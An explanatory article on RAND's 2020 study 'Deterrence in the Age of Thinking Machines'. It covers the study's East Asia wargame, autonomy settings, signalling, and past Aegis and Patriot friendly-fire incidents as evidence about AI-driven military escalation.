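# Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines: RAND's 2020 Study of AI and Military Escalation

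## The report and the ideas it builds on

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* is a study of how artificial intelligence (AI) and autonomous weapons could change the way states deter one another and the way their conflicts escalate. The RAND Corporation, an American nonprofit research institution, published it in February 2020. Its first-listed author, Yuna Huh Wong, designs wargames, in which people play the sides in a conflict and their decisions change what happens next. Her eight co-authors, in alphabetical order, were Sebastian Joon Bae, Robert Button, Aaron Frank, Benjamin Harris, Burgess Laird, Osonde Osoba, Randall Steeb and John Yurchak.

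RAND calls the study exploratory and limits it to conventional (non-nuclear) crises and conflicts. Its two main parts are a wargame set in a future East Asia and an analysis of how machines would affect the signals on which deterrence depends.

Deterrence has always involved some humans trying to dissuade other humans. The study examines what happens to deterrence when the thinking on each side is no longer purely human. Wong put the wargame's version of this question more bluntly in a RAND interview, *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020): "If you make decisions at machine speeds, can things escalate at machine speeds?" Machine speed here means a pace of decision and action, set by computers, that is too fast for people to review each step.

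In 2020 the question was still partly about the future, because neither the United States nor China had deployed large numbers of autonomous fighting machines near a likely battlefield. A December 2020 article from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese policy foundation, lists both countries' plans. The United States announced its "Third Offset Strategy", which relied on new military technology, in 2014, and the Pentagon followed with an AI strategy in 2019. China set a goal in 2017 of leading the world in AI by 2030.

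Laird, one of the report's nine authors, described the advantages of such machines in a separate essay on American and Russian forces, *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020). A remotely piloted drone needs a radio link to its operators, which adds delay and can be jammed. Autonomous weapons can operate without that link, need no rotating teams of trained pilots, and can fight in swarms of hundreds or thousands that are cheap enough to lose. Laird accepts these advantages but worries that planners had given them far more attention than the risks.

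### Deterrence, signalling and crisis stability

Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to act by making the expected losses, or the chance of failure, too high. In an invented example, a large country (the claimant) wants an island that belongs to a small neighbour (the owner). The claimant values the island at 100 units and expects an invasion to bring losses of 40 units, whether or not it succeeds. If it thinks it has a 60 per cent chance of success, its expected gain is 0.6 × 100 − 40 = 20, so it has a reason to invade.

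The owner can change that calculation in two ways. The first, which strategists call deterrence by denial, is to make an attack less likely to succeed. Sea mines and coastal missiles might cut the chance of success to 30 per cent, so that the claimant expects 0.3 × 100 − 40 = −10. The second, deterrence by punishment, is to threaten retaliation, which might raise the claimant's expected losses to 70 and also give −10 (0.6 × 100 − 70).

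The arithmetic is simple, but all the numbers that matter are the claimant's private judgments. According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, deterrence requires a rational opponent, the capability to carry out the threat, and credible signals of intent. Even rationality is hard to judge. A government that has staked its survival on the island may value it at 500, and would then see good reason for an invasion that looks irrational to outsiders. So the owner has to know what this particular claimant wants and fears, and which messages it will believe. That knowledge takes years to build, and people often misjudge other people.

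Extended deterrence is harder still. Suppose the owner has a treaty with a distant power, the protector, which promises to defend the island. The claimant must believe that the protector would fight over somebody else's island. The owner must believe it too, or it may give in to the claimant's demands or start arming itself in ways the protector dislikes.

Words alone rarely convince either of them, so protectors station troops abroad. During the Cold War, for example, the American garrison in West Berlin was far too small to hold the city against the Soviet army. But an attack would have killed Americans, and Washington would then have found it very hard to stay out of the war. The RAND wargame was able to probe whether a garrison of machines could be as convincing.

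Stationing troops is a form of signalling, which means using acts or statements to show an opponent or an ally one's resolve, restraint or intentions. A single act often has to convey more than one of these. The protector can show resolve by sending a destroyer to the island, and restraint by keeping it well away from the claimant's coast. The claimant's admirals may misread either message, taking the voyage for the first move of an attack or the distance for timidity. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at interpreting such signals, especially signals that one side wants to calm things down.

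Crisis stability is the degree to which opponents in a confrontation can avoid war without either feeling pressure to strike first. Laird takes the concept from Forrest Morgan, a RAND colleague, who stresses that the aim is to avoid war "without backing down". Avoiding war by surrendering doesn't count, since a state can always do that.

A crisis is unstable when each side has a strong reason to attack first. Suppose the claimant and the protector each keep their aircraft on a few exposed airfields, so that whoever attacks first will destroy most of the other's aircraft on the ground. Neither government wants a war, but each knows that the other faces the same temptation, so waiting is risky. If both sides instead spread their aircraft among hardened shelters, the pressure to attack first mostly disappears, even though the governments are no friendlier and have the same number of aircraft.

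Stability depends on the kinds of weapons each side has and how it positions them, as well as on what anyone intends. Commanders and political leaders can want different things from these forces. Laird, citing the scholar Alexander George, notes that the speed and surprise that make a force effective also make it harder for leaders to stay in control of events.

### Inadvertent and accidental escalation

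Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as significant. A side can therefore escalate without thinking it has, if its opponent regards the increase as significant.

That is inadvertent escalation: a deliberate act whose author did not expect the other side to see it as escalatory. Laird offers a hypothetical case set in the Baltic around 2030. NATO is trying to expel a Russian invasion force, and it sends swarms of autonomous weapons against air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. For NATO this is an ordinary step in a conventional campaign. But Russia's nuclear forces rely on some of the same radars and command networks. Moscow could conclude that NATO is preparing to disarm it, and feel pressure to use nuclear weapons while it still can. (The underlying argument, that conventional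 attacks can look like attacks on a nuclear arsenal, is Caitlin Talmadge's, a political scientist at Georgetown.)

Accidental escalation starts with an event nobody intended, such as a malfunction or a mistaken engagement. For example, an air-defence system might misidentify an airliner as a bomber and shoot it down.

Accidental and inadvertent escalation call for different remedies. Better sensors or more testing might save the airliner, but they would not help in Kaliningrad, where every weapon worked properly and hit its intended target. The problem there was that NATO did not understand how the attack would look from Moscow. The main finding of Wong and colleagues concerns inadvertent escalation, so their study is not mostly a warning about malfunctioning robots. The terms are easy to confuse because RAND also refers to past cases of "inadvertent engagement" of friendly or civilian targets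 by autonomous systems, which count as accidents.

In a real crisis, a country may find it hard to tell whether the other side's machine made an error or carried out a deliberate hostile act. A paper in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, lists this difficulty among three ways in which automated and autonomous systems drive escalation. The side whose system shot down the airliner knows it was a mistake, but the other side has only the wreckage and an apology to judge by.

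The best-known picture of escalation comes from Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who worked at RAND before founding the Hudson Institute. In *On Escalation* (1965), Kahn described conflict as a ladder of 44 rungs, from an "ostensible crisis" at the bottom to all-out nuclear "spasm" war at the top. On any rung, each side's leaders can stop, look at what the other side has done, and choose whether to climb, stay or come down. Kahn offered the ladder as a metaphor, and real opponents can skip rungs or disagree about which one they are on. But the metaphor depends on there being time to stop, which machine speed threatens, and on a person making the choice, which autonomy threatens. RAND's published summary of the 2020 study does not mention the ladder, and none of the findings listed there depends on it.

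### Who decides, and who is aboard

An autonomous system, once activated, can carry out some or all of its tasks without further human direction. Those tasks may include choosing and attacking targets. The system's autonomy setting is how much it may do without human approval, and there are three settings. With a human *in the loop*, a person must approve each attack. With a human *on the loop*, the machine attacks on its own while a supervisor watches and may veto an attack. With the human *out of the loop*, nobody is involved after activation.

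The "loop" is a decision cycle. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (2018) compares it to US Air Force colonel John Boyd's cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Boyd thought the side that completes the cycle faster gains the advantage, which is largely why armed forces are tempted to take people out of it.

Some weapons can be switched from one setting to another. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, quotes an account of one system that can run in any of the three ways, "depending on the preference of the operator". The missile defences on a modern warship can likewise respond automatically or leave room for a person to intervene, and the ship looks the same to an opponent either way. Because people can change the setting, they can also use it to send a message, as the players in RAND's wargame did.

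How much choice there is depends on the task. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, drawing on a chart by Wong and colleagues, sorts autonomous systems in two ways. The first is by whether they are software without a body ("autonomy at rest") or machines that move ("autonomy in motion"). The second is by whether decisions are made at machine speed or slowly enough for people to take part.

| | Decides at machine speed | Slow enough for people to take part |
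|---|---|---|
| Autonomy at rest | Automatic defence against cyber or electronic attack | Software that combines battlefield information and advises commanders |
| Autonomy in motion | Systems that intercept missiles or anti-tank rockets | Weapons that loiter and search for targets; supply vehicles |

For systems in the left-hand column, waiting for approval can mean losing whatever the system was supposed to protect, so people tend to be on the loop or out of it. People can stay in the loop for systems in the right-hand column. According to the foundation's article, the faster systems are generally riskier, with exceptions such as missile interceptors, which are fast but defensive.

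A person can also be formally in the loop and still have very little control, as when a supervisor has only two seconds to use a veto. The article points out that if a system cannot explain its recommendation in terms a person can follow, the person can do little except go along with it, even with all day to decide.

Whether a weapon has a crew aboard is a separate question from whether a human or a computer controls when it fires. RAND's terms "manned" and "unmanned" refer only to the presence of a crew. The Forge similarly distinguishes uncrewed vehicles under remote control from autonomous ones. A remotely piloted drone has nobody aboard, but a person flies it and decides when it fires. A warship with its missile defences on automatic may have hundreds of sailors aboard, but a computer controls when those defences fire. A piloted fighter has a human aboard who also decides when to fire,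 while a loitering weapon that selects its own targets has no crew and no human controlling when it fires.

The difference matters for deterrence because crew and control affect separate things. Removing a ship's crew changes what its owner loses if somebody sinks it, and therefore how angry the owner will be and how much the ship's presence proves about the owner's commitment. Automating the ship's decisions changes how fast it reacts and whether an opponent can predict its actions. In the island example, the protector could replace its destroyer's crew with remote operators and leave every decision to humans. It could also keep the crew and let software make the decisions, which would risk the sailors' lives on choices none of them had made.

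RAND's main conclusion is that decision-making by machines can cause inadvertent escalation or change how deterrence works. It attributes these risks to the speed of machine decisions, to differences in how machines and humans understand a situation, and to many countries' willingness to use autonomous systems that are still developing and with which they have little experience. RAND adds that planning had not kept pace with these dangers, and that planners and decision-makers need to start thinking about them before such systems meet in a conflict.

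## The wargame: design, events and limits

The wargame is set in a future East Asia where China is the dominant power. The United States, Japan and South Korea are trying to balance against it, and every side has AI and autonomous systems. Wong outlined this scenario in her RAND interview, and Junichi Fukuda recounts the game move by move in an article for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation.

According to Fukuda, the two sides combined people and machines in opposite ways. Japan and the United States mostly left decisions to people and sent machines to the front. China gave many battlefield decisions to AI, including a central decision-support system called Laoshi. But China had been slow to modernise its forces, so many of the ships and submarines carrying out those decisions still had people aboard.

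Wong, Fukuda and RAND's published summary leave out much of what a reader needs to judge the design, including the number of players and their backgrounds, which countries had their own teams, how many turns the teams played, and how the organisers decided whether a missile hit its target. South Korea is part of the scenario but takes no separate action in Fukuda's account, which does not mention North Korea. The missing details can change a result. A retired admiral and a graduate student may react differently to the loss of a cargo ship, and an umpire who lets more missiles through the defences will get a bloodier game.

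### How the game unfolded

China opened by declaring that it would impose its will on the region. The United States answered with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi. Fukuda reports that the attack achieved little because China's carriers were not very modern and barely relied on the AI system.

Japan and the United States then held large exercises around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers and China claims. They set their warships' missile defences to fully autonomous, so the systems could fire without anyone's approval. China only watched the exercises.

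China next tried to blockade Japan. On instructions from its AI, it sent a single destroyer to close a single port. A blockade usually works by cutting off enough trade to hurt, and Japan has many ports. If a human admiral had made this decision, the Americans might have read it as a token warning or a test of their reactions. Because it came from an AI, they could see no point in it, and the blockade failed.

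China then began unrestricted submarine operations, in which merchant ships are targets as well as warships. It used AI and ship-launched drones to keep Japanese civilian vessels in port, and it sank an unmanned Japanese cargo ship. Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down some of their unmanned autonomous anti-submarine aircraft.

Up to this point the conflict resembled a world that Wong and her colleagues had speculated about, where "only robots destroy each other and nobody even cares or notices", as she put it in the RAND interview. But the Japanese and American side decided that China's behaviour had become unacceptable and sank a crewed Chinese submarine.

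Those were the first human deaths. "It was a different game after that," Wong recalled. China retaliated with a full-scale missile attack on the Japanese and American fleets around the Senkakus. Despite their missile defences, the fleets suffered damage and casualties and withdrew beyond the range of China's missiles. China declared victory. Play stopped there, although the American side said it would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers if the game had continued.

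Fukuda attributes the escalation to two features of the machines. The Americans could not work out the purpose of the AI-directed blockade, and China may have seen attacks on unmanned targets as low-risk because nobody would die. If China expected its opponents to tolerate the loss of a cargo ship and some aircraft, the escalation was inadvertent.

### The four findings from play

RAND draws four findings from the game:

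- Forces with people aboard may deter an opponent better than unmanned forces do.
- A protector that switches to unmanned systems may not appear less committed to its ally's security.
- Players used their choice of autonomy setting to show resolve and commitment.
- Inadvertent escalation did occur during play, because autonomous systems acted so fast.

Using autonomy settings as signals is perhaps the least obvious of these. *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence* (Sacks, 2023) explains the logic, citing the RAND report. A country that openly switches a weapon to autonomous operation shows its opponent that the weapon will fire if anyone crosses a set line, with no hesitant human there to stop it. Kahn illustrated the same idea with a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window.

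Changing a ship's setting has two weaknesses as a signal that throwing away a steering wheel does not. The other driver can see the wheel go, but a ship looks the same on any setting, so the opponent has to learn of the change some other way and believe it. The ship's owner can also switch the setting back. Fukuda describes players changing a setting only at the Senkakus, where China simply observed. China may have felt deterred, or it may have had no plans to attack, so it is unclear whether the signal worked.

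The findings about manned and unmanned systems seem to conflict. If crews make a force a better deterrent, removing them should look like a weaker commitment.

One way to reconcile them is to separate the question of whether a protector will fight for its ally from the question of what an opponent can get away with before the fight starts. In the island example, suppose the protector replaces one destroyer and its crew of 300 with four unmanned ships that carry more missiles between them. The island's owner sees that the protector is still spending heavily on its defence, and may feel at least as safe as before. The claimant may also accept that the protector would resist an invasion. But it can now sink one of the four ships as a warning without killing anybody, which it could not do when the only ship there was the destroyer. Small attacks have therefore become less risky for the claimant,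 even though the protector's commitment looks as firm as before.

This is roughly what happened in the game, where China attacked unmanned ships and aircraft while the American commitment to Japan was plainly intact. But the reconciliation should not reassure allies too much. RAND says only that the replacement "may not" look like a reduced commitment, and it still lists the ability to reassure allies among the things unmanned systems could affect.

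The idea that manned systems deter better than unmanned ones also gets less support from the events than it first seems to. Japan and the United States sank the Chinese submarine even though it had a crew, and China fired missiles at the fleets even though there were people aboard. The game more clearly illustrates that killing people provokes a stronger response than destroying machines.

Putting a crew aboard a patrol can make an attack less likely but also make any attack more likely to lead to war. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an opponent has a 50 per cent chance of attacking an unmanned patrol, and that such an attack leads to war one time in ten. The risk of war is 0.5 × 0.1, or 5 per cent. If a crew lowers the chance of an attack to 10 per cent, but an attack then leads to war six times in ten, the risk is 0.1 × 0.6, or 6 per cent, so war is slightly more likely even though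 the crew deters most attacks.

The finding about speed answers Wong's original question, and RAND states it without a "may". Wong similarly said that the machines escalated "in ways that humans didn't expect and couldn't manage". Neither RAND's summary nor the interview identifies which act of escalation resulted from speed, and there is no obvious candidate among the moves that Fukuda describes. A blockade by one destroyer is slow. The sinking of the submarine, which caused the first deaths, followed a decision by the side that had mostly kept people in charge. Fukuda's explanation relies on the machines' puzzling behaviour and the low threshold for attacking them, and would apply equally to slow machines.

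Fukuda also reports RAND's conclusion that the Japanese and American approach was less escalatory than China's, because people made the decisions and could intervene, and losses of unmanned vehicles were easier to bear. But this approach left Japan and the United States reacting to China, which largely determined when the conflict escalated. If this holds in general, a country that acts more cautiously gives up the initiative.

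### What a single game can show

*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) distinguishes exploratory wargames, which examine a new problem, from games designed for repeated play. The game in Wong's study is exploratory. RAND's summary refers to "a wargame" in the singular, and mentions neither repeat runs nor a comparison game in which the same countries faced the same crisis without autonomous systems.

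Nobody can say how much autonomy contributed to the escalation without a comparison game using entirely human forces. Submarine attacks on merchant ships can widen a war with no computers involved. Germany's U-boat campaign helped bring the United States into the First World War in 1917. A Chinese team with entirely human forces might also have tried a blockade, moved on to submarines and eventually fired missiles at the Senkakus.

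To find out whether autonomous systems made deaths more likely, the organisers would have to run the crisis many times, with and without those systems, and assign the players at random. If people died in 15 of 20 games with autonomy and in only 5 of 20 without it, autonomy would be a likely cause. We can learn very little from a single game about how often people would die. Even if deaths occurred in only one game in ten, RAND could have happened to run that one.

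Some later designers have moved towards controlled experiments. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, designed the 2023 crisis games in its study *Algorithmic Stability* as a randomised trial. Advocates of this approach, writing in the defence publication War on the Rocks, call for games that control variables and run often enough for statistical analysis, so that the field can "move beyond anecdote".

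The lack of repetition also weakens the conclusion about initiative. China differed from its opponents in who made its decisions and how many people it put at risk, but it also started the crisis by announcing that it would impose its will on the region. A team with that aim would probably take the initiative whatever forces it had. The players' personalities may also have mattered, and Fukuda warns that wargame results depend on the participants. A second game with the same teams and the forces swapped would have helped separate these explanations.

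A larger difficulty is that people partly decide what the machines in a wargame do. A player, an umpire or a designer who had written the rules beforehand had to decide that China's AI would send one destroyer to one port. If that person expected AI to do baffling things, the AI in the game would do them, and the Americans would be bewildered as a result.

Machine speed is even harder to represent, because the players cannot act that fast. An umpire might tell both teams that their unmanned ships have already exchanged fire and that no commander had time to intervene. The teams' alarm would be real, and their response could be very informative. But the exchange of fire would not be evidence of how real machines would behave, because the umpire would have assumed it.

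Panda and Reddie note that wargames in general produce data about human judgment. This game is therefore better evidence for some of RAND's findings than for others. Players changed an autonomy setting to show resolve and responded more violently to deaths than to wreckage. Those choices are evidence of how people behave around autonomous weapons, though a real cabinet may react differently from players in a conference room. How real autonomous systems would behave towards each other is mostly an engineering question, and a game can only explore what would follow from different answers.

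People played the part of the machines in the wargame, so it could hardly have demonstrated how well real autonomous systems understand signals. Sacks nevertheless cites the RAND report to support a statement that recent wargames "have demonstrated" that autonomous systems are less capable of understanding signals. In RAND's own summary, that idea is a prediction ("will likely be worse") and appears among the implications for deterrence, separately from the insights from the game.

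Wargames also risk favouring action. Wong says that a good game makes it easy for participants to be active and become immersed. That is sensible advice for a designer, but in a real crisis the best move is often to wait, and waiting is dull for players. Players who know that a game is about AI and escalation may also look for escalation.

Wong's case for games does not depend on their being good experiments. In the RAND interview, she cites Thomas Schelling, a Nobel-winning economist who took part in RAND's wargaming, as saying that even very intelligent people cannot list the things that have not occurred to them. An analyst can only estimate the odds of dangers already on a list, but players facing live opponents may encounter one that is missing from it.

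The robots-only war is a good example. Wong and her colleagues had thought of it before play began, and it seems fairly stable, since each side loses only equipment. The game produced a specific way for it to break down. One side treats attacks on unmanned systems as minor, and the other gets tired of losing them and responds with an attack that kills people. A single believable example is enough to show that something could happen. Analysts don't have to trust the wargame to take this one seriously, because they can check each step against history, experiments or other games.

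Schelling's argument is a good reason to run such a game, but not to treat its outcome as a forecast. RAND mostly avoids doing so. It calls the study an initial examination and recommends playing additional scenarios at the operational level (the conduct of military campaigns) and the strategic level (the decisions of governments).

When a game is played only once or twice, Panda and Reddie see much of its value in how and why the players reached their decisions, so they consider the discussion after play essential. RAND's summary gives the lessons but not the players' reasoning, which leaves several possible explanations for the most important decision in the game, the Japanese and American side's sinking of the submarine. That side may have run out of other ways to protect shipping, in which case more escorts might have prevented the first deaths. Or it may have concluded from the strange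 blockade that China's AI could not be reasoned with. In that case, more escorts would not have helped much, but a direct line to a human commander in Beijing might have.

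## How machines change deterrence and signalling

With machines on both sides, RAND argues, deterrence no longer depends only on people understanding other people. It also requires understanding along several additional pathways. In the island example, imagine that the claimant and the protector both keep autonomous ships near the island. The two governments still have to read each other correctly, and five other things now have to go right as well:

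- People have to understand their own machines. The protector's leaders may believe they have ordered a cautious patrol, while the ships' software treats any fast boat within two kilometres as an attacker.
- People have to understand the opponent's machines. If the claimant's ships suddenly turn towards the protector's, an admiral has to work out whether the cause is an order from the capital, a routine search pattern or a fault.
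- Machines have to understand their own people. A naval officer knows roughly what "defend the island without provoking anyone" means, but software needs some definition of provoking.
- Machines have to understand the opponent's people. A crewed destroyer that stops just short of the island's waters may be showing restraint, but a system that tracks only range and speed will register a target within reach.
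- Machines have to understand the opponent's machines. Two systems that each work sensibly alone can set each other off if each classifies the other's defensive manoeuvres as preparations for an attack.

The behaviour of even very capable machines can be hard to interpret. In August 2020 an AI system built by Heron Systems beat a human F-16 pilot in a simulated dogfight organised by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Johnson (2020), in *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, notes that the system flew at its opponent at close range and did not let up until the last possible moment. A human pilot who did that in a real aircraft would be showing a willingness to die, but the software faced no such risk, so its manoeuvre was not evidence of anyone's resolve.

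People who misunderstand their own machines can also mislead the other side without meaning to. If a patrol fires on a fishing boat, the protector's leaders may trust the software and announce that the boat must have been hostile. The claimant, who knows it was a fishing boat, would probably conclude that they were covering up a deliberate attack.

### Combinations of people and machines

RAND expects the mix of human and artificial agents on each side to affect how a conflict escalates. There are four basic combinations, depending on who makes the decisions and whether anyone is aboard:

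| | People aboard | Nobody aboard |
|---|---|---|
| People decide | Traditional forces: time to reconsider, but losses can mean deaths | Lower risk of escalation: time to reconsider, and losses are easier to bear |
| Machines decide | Higher risk: decisions are fast or puzzling, and lives depend on them | Higher risk, but each mistake costs less |

According to Johnson, RAND prefers human decisions because people allow more time to find a way out of a crisis and understand signals better. Having machines decide for crewed forces looks like the worst combination, because a decision that no person made can kill people, and their government then has to respond to the deaths.

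Johnson presents the ratings as tentative findings of the wargame, but RAND lists the subject among its broader implications for deterrence. The game mostly matched a side with unmanned forces and humans making the decisions against a side with crewed forces and machines making the decisions. It therefore offers little evidence about a conflict fought entirely by machines, and Johnson calls the analysis of such a conflict the most speculative part.

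The safer combination may also be hard to keep. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), point out that autonomous systems can react faster than systems under human control. A country that leaves decisions to people may fear losing to one that does not, and hand more decisions to machines as a crisis gets worse, when human judgment would be most useful.

### Why de-escalation is hard to recognise

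Deterrence works only if the opponent believes both the threat that it will suffer if it attacks and the promise that it will not suffer if it holds back. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, takes this point from Thomas Schelling and argues that autonomy affects the threat and the promise differently. A weapon that fires without waiting for permission can make the threat more believable. But the promise becomes much less believable if nobody can call the weapon back, or if the opponent isn't sure whether anybody can.

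Such promises can help to end a crisis. Johnson's example is President Kennedy's public pledge not to invade Cuba, which helped to resolve the 1962 missile crisis. Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* quotes military scholars who say that Kennedy's central question was how far the Soviet Union was willing to go. Cameras and radar cannot measure that willingness, though they can help to count missiles.

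RAND predicts that machines will have particular trouble with signals of de-escalation. This is plausible, partly because these signals often consist of doing less. If the claimant withdraws six of its ten ships from the island, it may want to negotiate, refuel or regroup for an attack. The radar tracks could be identical in all three cases. A diplomat would also consider what the claimant's ministers had said that morning and how they had behaved in earlier crises.

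Laird worries that an autonomous weapon programmed to exploit every tactical opportunity would treat such a withdrawal as a chance to attack. It might also mistake a show of resolve for preparations to strike. Real signals often combine withdrawal with a show of resolve, because a government that wants to back down usually also wants to look strong. Training a machine to tell these intentions apart is hard, since there have been few serious crises between major powers and historians still disagree about what the participants meant.

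AI could also help states read each other's signals. Lonergan argues that better analysis of an opponent's intentions would make deterrence more effective, provided the algorithms are reliable and their data are not too biased. Modern language models can explain why a navy might pull back its ships to ease tensions, which few people would have expected of software in early 2020. RAND's prediction therefore looks stronger for systems that must fire weapons within seconds, based on a few sensor readings, than for slower systems that advise leaders.

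### What unmanned forces do to an ally's confidence

Unmanned forces could strengthen or weaken an ally's confidence in its protector. A protector loses less when it fights with machines, so the ally has more reason to believe that it will keep its promise to fight. But a protector that has lost only machines can abandon the ally more easily than one that has lost a garrison of soldiers like West Berlin's.

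Which effect is larger may depend on what the machines do well. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2023), a doctoral dissertation, recommends making American commitments more credible with technology that improves the chance of winning and lowers the cost of mobilising, rather than technology that only makes fighting cheaper. By that standard, unmanned ships should reassure the island's owner if they make an invasion more likely to fail.

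The protector's response to a loss would also matter. CNA's *Impact of Unmanned Systems to Escalation Dynamics* argues that people value a system differently when it has no crew, which changes how much risk they will take with it and how willing they are to protect it. If the claimant sinks three unmanned ships and the protector only sends a diplomatic protest, the owner may wonder what the protector would consider serious.

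If the protector's autonomous ships can open fire without human approval, they could start a war along the protected country's coast that neither government chose. That country might want the ships to leave for this reason, even if it had never doubted the protector's commitment.

### How much can happen before leaders decide

Speed makes these misunderstandings harder to correct. Suppose two groups of autonomous ships exchange fire every five seconds, and their governments need ten minutes to find out what is happening and agree on an order. These numbers are invented and are not RAND's. Ten minutes is 600 seconds, so 120 exchanges can take place before anyone tells the ships to stop.

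This result depends heavily on the assumption that exchanges are five seconds apart. Computers may decide almost instantly, but missiles take time to reach their targets. An anti-ship missile travelling at 900 kilometres an hour takes two minutes to cover 30 kilometres. If each exchange takes that long, only five fit into ten minutes. A five-second gap is more realistic for electronic attacks, or for drones fighting at close range.

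An American destroyer has fewer than a hundred missile launch cells, so at one cell per exchange it would empty them in about eight minutes. If a local commander could order a halt within 30 seconds, there would be time for only six exchanges.

Pre-set limits on return fire can change the outcome even more. Suppose one side fires 16 missiles, and the software on both sides responds to each volley five seconds later with half as many. The replies are 8, 4, 2 and 1, and the shooting stops after 20 seconds and 31 missiles.

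If only one side follows this rule, the shooting may continue. When the other side answers with twice as many missiles as it receives, the volleys alternate between 16 and 32 until one side runs out. The exchange dies down only if the two sides' ratios of missiles fired to missiles received multiply to less than one. The product is ¼ when both sides halve their responses, but 1 when one side halves and the other doubles.

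A fixed cap does not depend on the opponent in the same way. Ships that need human approval to fire more than two volleys will stop after two, however the other side behaves, but they may be sunk while they wait for approval.

Autonomy can give leaders more time in other ways. For example, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green suggest that it could make military communications more resilient. A government that can still reach its forces after an attack has less reason to give them orders in advance, or to assume the worst when they go silent.

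### Past mistaken attacks

RAND suggests that past attacks by autonomous systems on friendly or civilian targets may help explain how more advanced systems fail. Johnson cites its analysis of errors involving three American defensive systems: Aegis, Patriot and Phalanx. The best-known cases involve Aegis and Patriot.

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which carried the Aegis system, was fighting Iranian gunboats when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, flying from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, and killed all 290 people aboard. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Friend or Foe* (1989), the ship evaluated the airliner as a hostile military aircraft and fired two missiles.

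Aegis had much of the information right, including that the airliner was climbing, but members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military accidents, argues that the crew were not solely to blame, because the way officials and contractors developed such systems "set end-users up to fail".

The Patriot errors came during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado, killing its crew of two. According to FlightGlobal (2004), British investigators found that the system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. They also suspected a power failure in the equipment that should have identified the Tornado as friendly. The battery's operators fired the missile themselves, although the battery was in "autonomous mode", which seems to have meant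 that it was working without its usual communications links.

The Los Angeles Times reported in *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that a Patriot battery locked its radar onto an American F-16 on 24 March. The pilot fired first and hit the radar. On 2 April another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over central Iraq and killed the pilot.

These cases support the claim that human approval is a weak safeguard when people have little time and trust their reading of the machine's output. The problem persists. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly-Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI Systems* notes that in December 2024 the crew of an American warship shot down an American jet they had mistaken for a Houthi missile. Both aviators survived.

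The cases are much weaker evidence of how often future systems will fail. Aegis and the Patriot followed rules that engineers had written, whereas many newer systems learn from examples and will make different kinds of mistakes. A list of accidents also leaves out the times the equipment worked.

These incidents are even weaker evidence about escalation. All began as accidents, while RAND's main concern is inadvertent escalation. The Patriots hit allied and American aircraft, so no opponent had a reason to retaliate. Iran did have a reason, but it accepted a UN ceasefire resolution in its war with Iraq about two weeks after losing the airliner. The F-16 incident comes closest to what RAND fears, since a machine's error made a person feel threatened enough to shoot first. It ended there because both sides belonged to the same invading force and could talk to each other.

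### Crises between the United States and Russia

Such mistakes would be more dangerous between opponents with nuclear weapons. In a June 2020 essay on the United States and Russia, Laird extends the argument from conventional war to the risk of nuclear use and lists misread restraint as one of four dangers.

Weapons that decide at machine speed also create pressure to strike first. A state facing them has reason to fear a sudden attack that would cripple its forces, and so to attack while those forces are intact. Laird expects a similar fear once a war has started. A government that thinks it could lose within hours may escalate early, possibly to nuclear weapons.

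Laird also fears that political leaders would lose control of events. Armed forces try to act faster than the opponent can decide, and Laird accepts that this works against a state like Iraq or Serbia. A nuclear power is different, because if the leaders in Moscow cannot keep up with the fighting, they will also find it hard to negotiate an end to it.

Laird thinks policymakers should perhaps worry most that conventional attacks could look like the start of an attack on Russia's nuclear forces, as in the Kaliningrad example. Moscow already sees American precision weapons this way, backed by missile defences that could intercept some of the Russian missiles that survived a first strike. Autonomous swarms would strengthen this suspicion.

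Laird did not expect Russia to match American autonomous weapons, because it was short of money and more likely to rely on nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. The war in Ukraine has made part of that forecast out of date. Russia now builds attack drones in very large numbers, although people still pilot many of them or set their targets in advance. But if Russia did fall behind in autonomous weapons, it would have more reason to threaten nuclear use early in a crisis.

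### Building restraint into machines

Engineers could prevent some of these dangers by making machines more cautious than people. An unmanned ship has no crew to protect, so it can wait to see whether an approaching boat is hostile, while a captain with 300 sailors aboard may feel obliged to fire. Software does not panic or want revenge. The *Vincennes* might not have fired if its software had blocked attacks on aircraft that were climbing away.

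Removing the crew also lowers the stakes when something goes wrong. On 14 March 2023 a Russian fighter broke the propeller of an American MQ-9 Reaper drone over the Black Sea, and the drone crashed. Jonathan Panter contrasts this with late 2022, when Russian aircraft nearly shot down a crewed British surveillance plane, which could have had severe consequences. The Russians probably expected no military retaliation for the drone, and there was none. Later experiments on drone losses also suggest that the stakes are lower when no crew is aboard.

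A limit such as "fire no more than two volleys without approval" is a good answer to the fear of 120 unstoppable exchanges. It is easy to write and can sit in ordinary software outside any AI system. A rule such as "hold fire if the opponent is trying to calm things down" is much harder, because the machine would have to recognise the attempt, and RAND doubts that it can. Engineers train modern AI systems on examples, so they cannot be sure that such a rule will work in a crisis unlike any in the training data.

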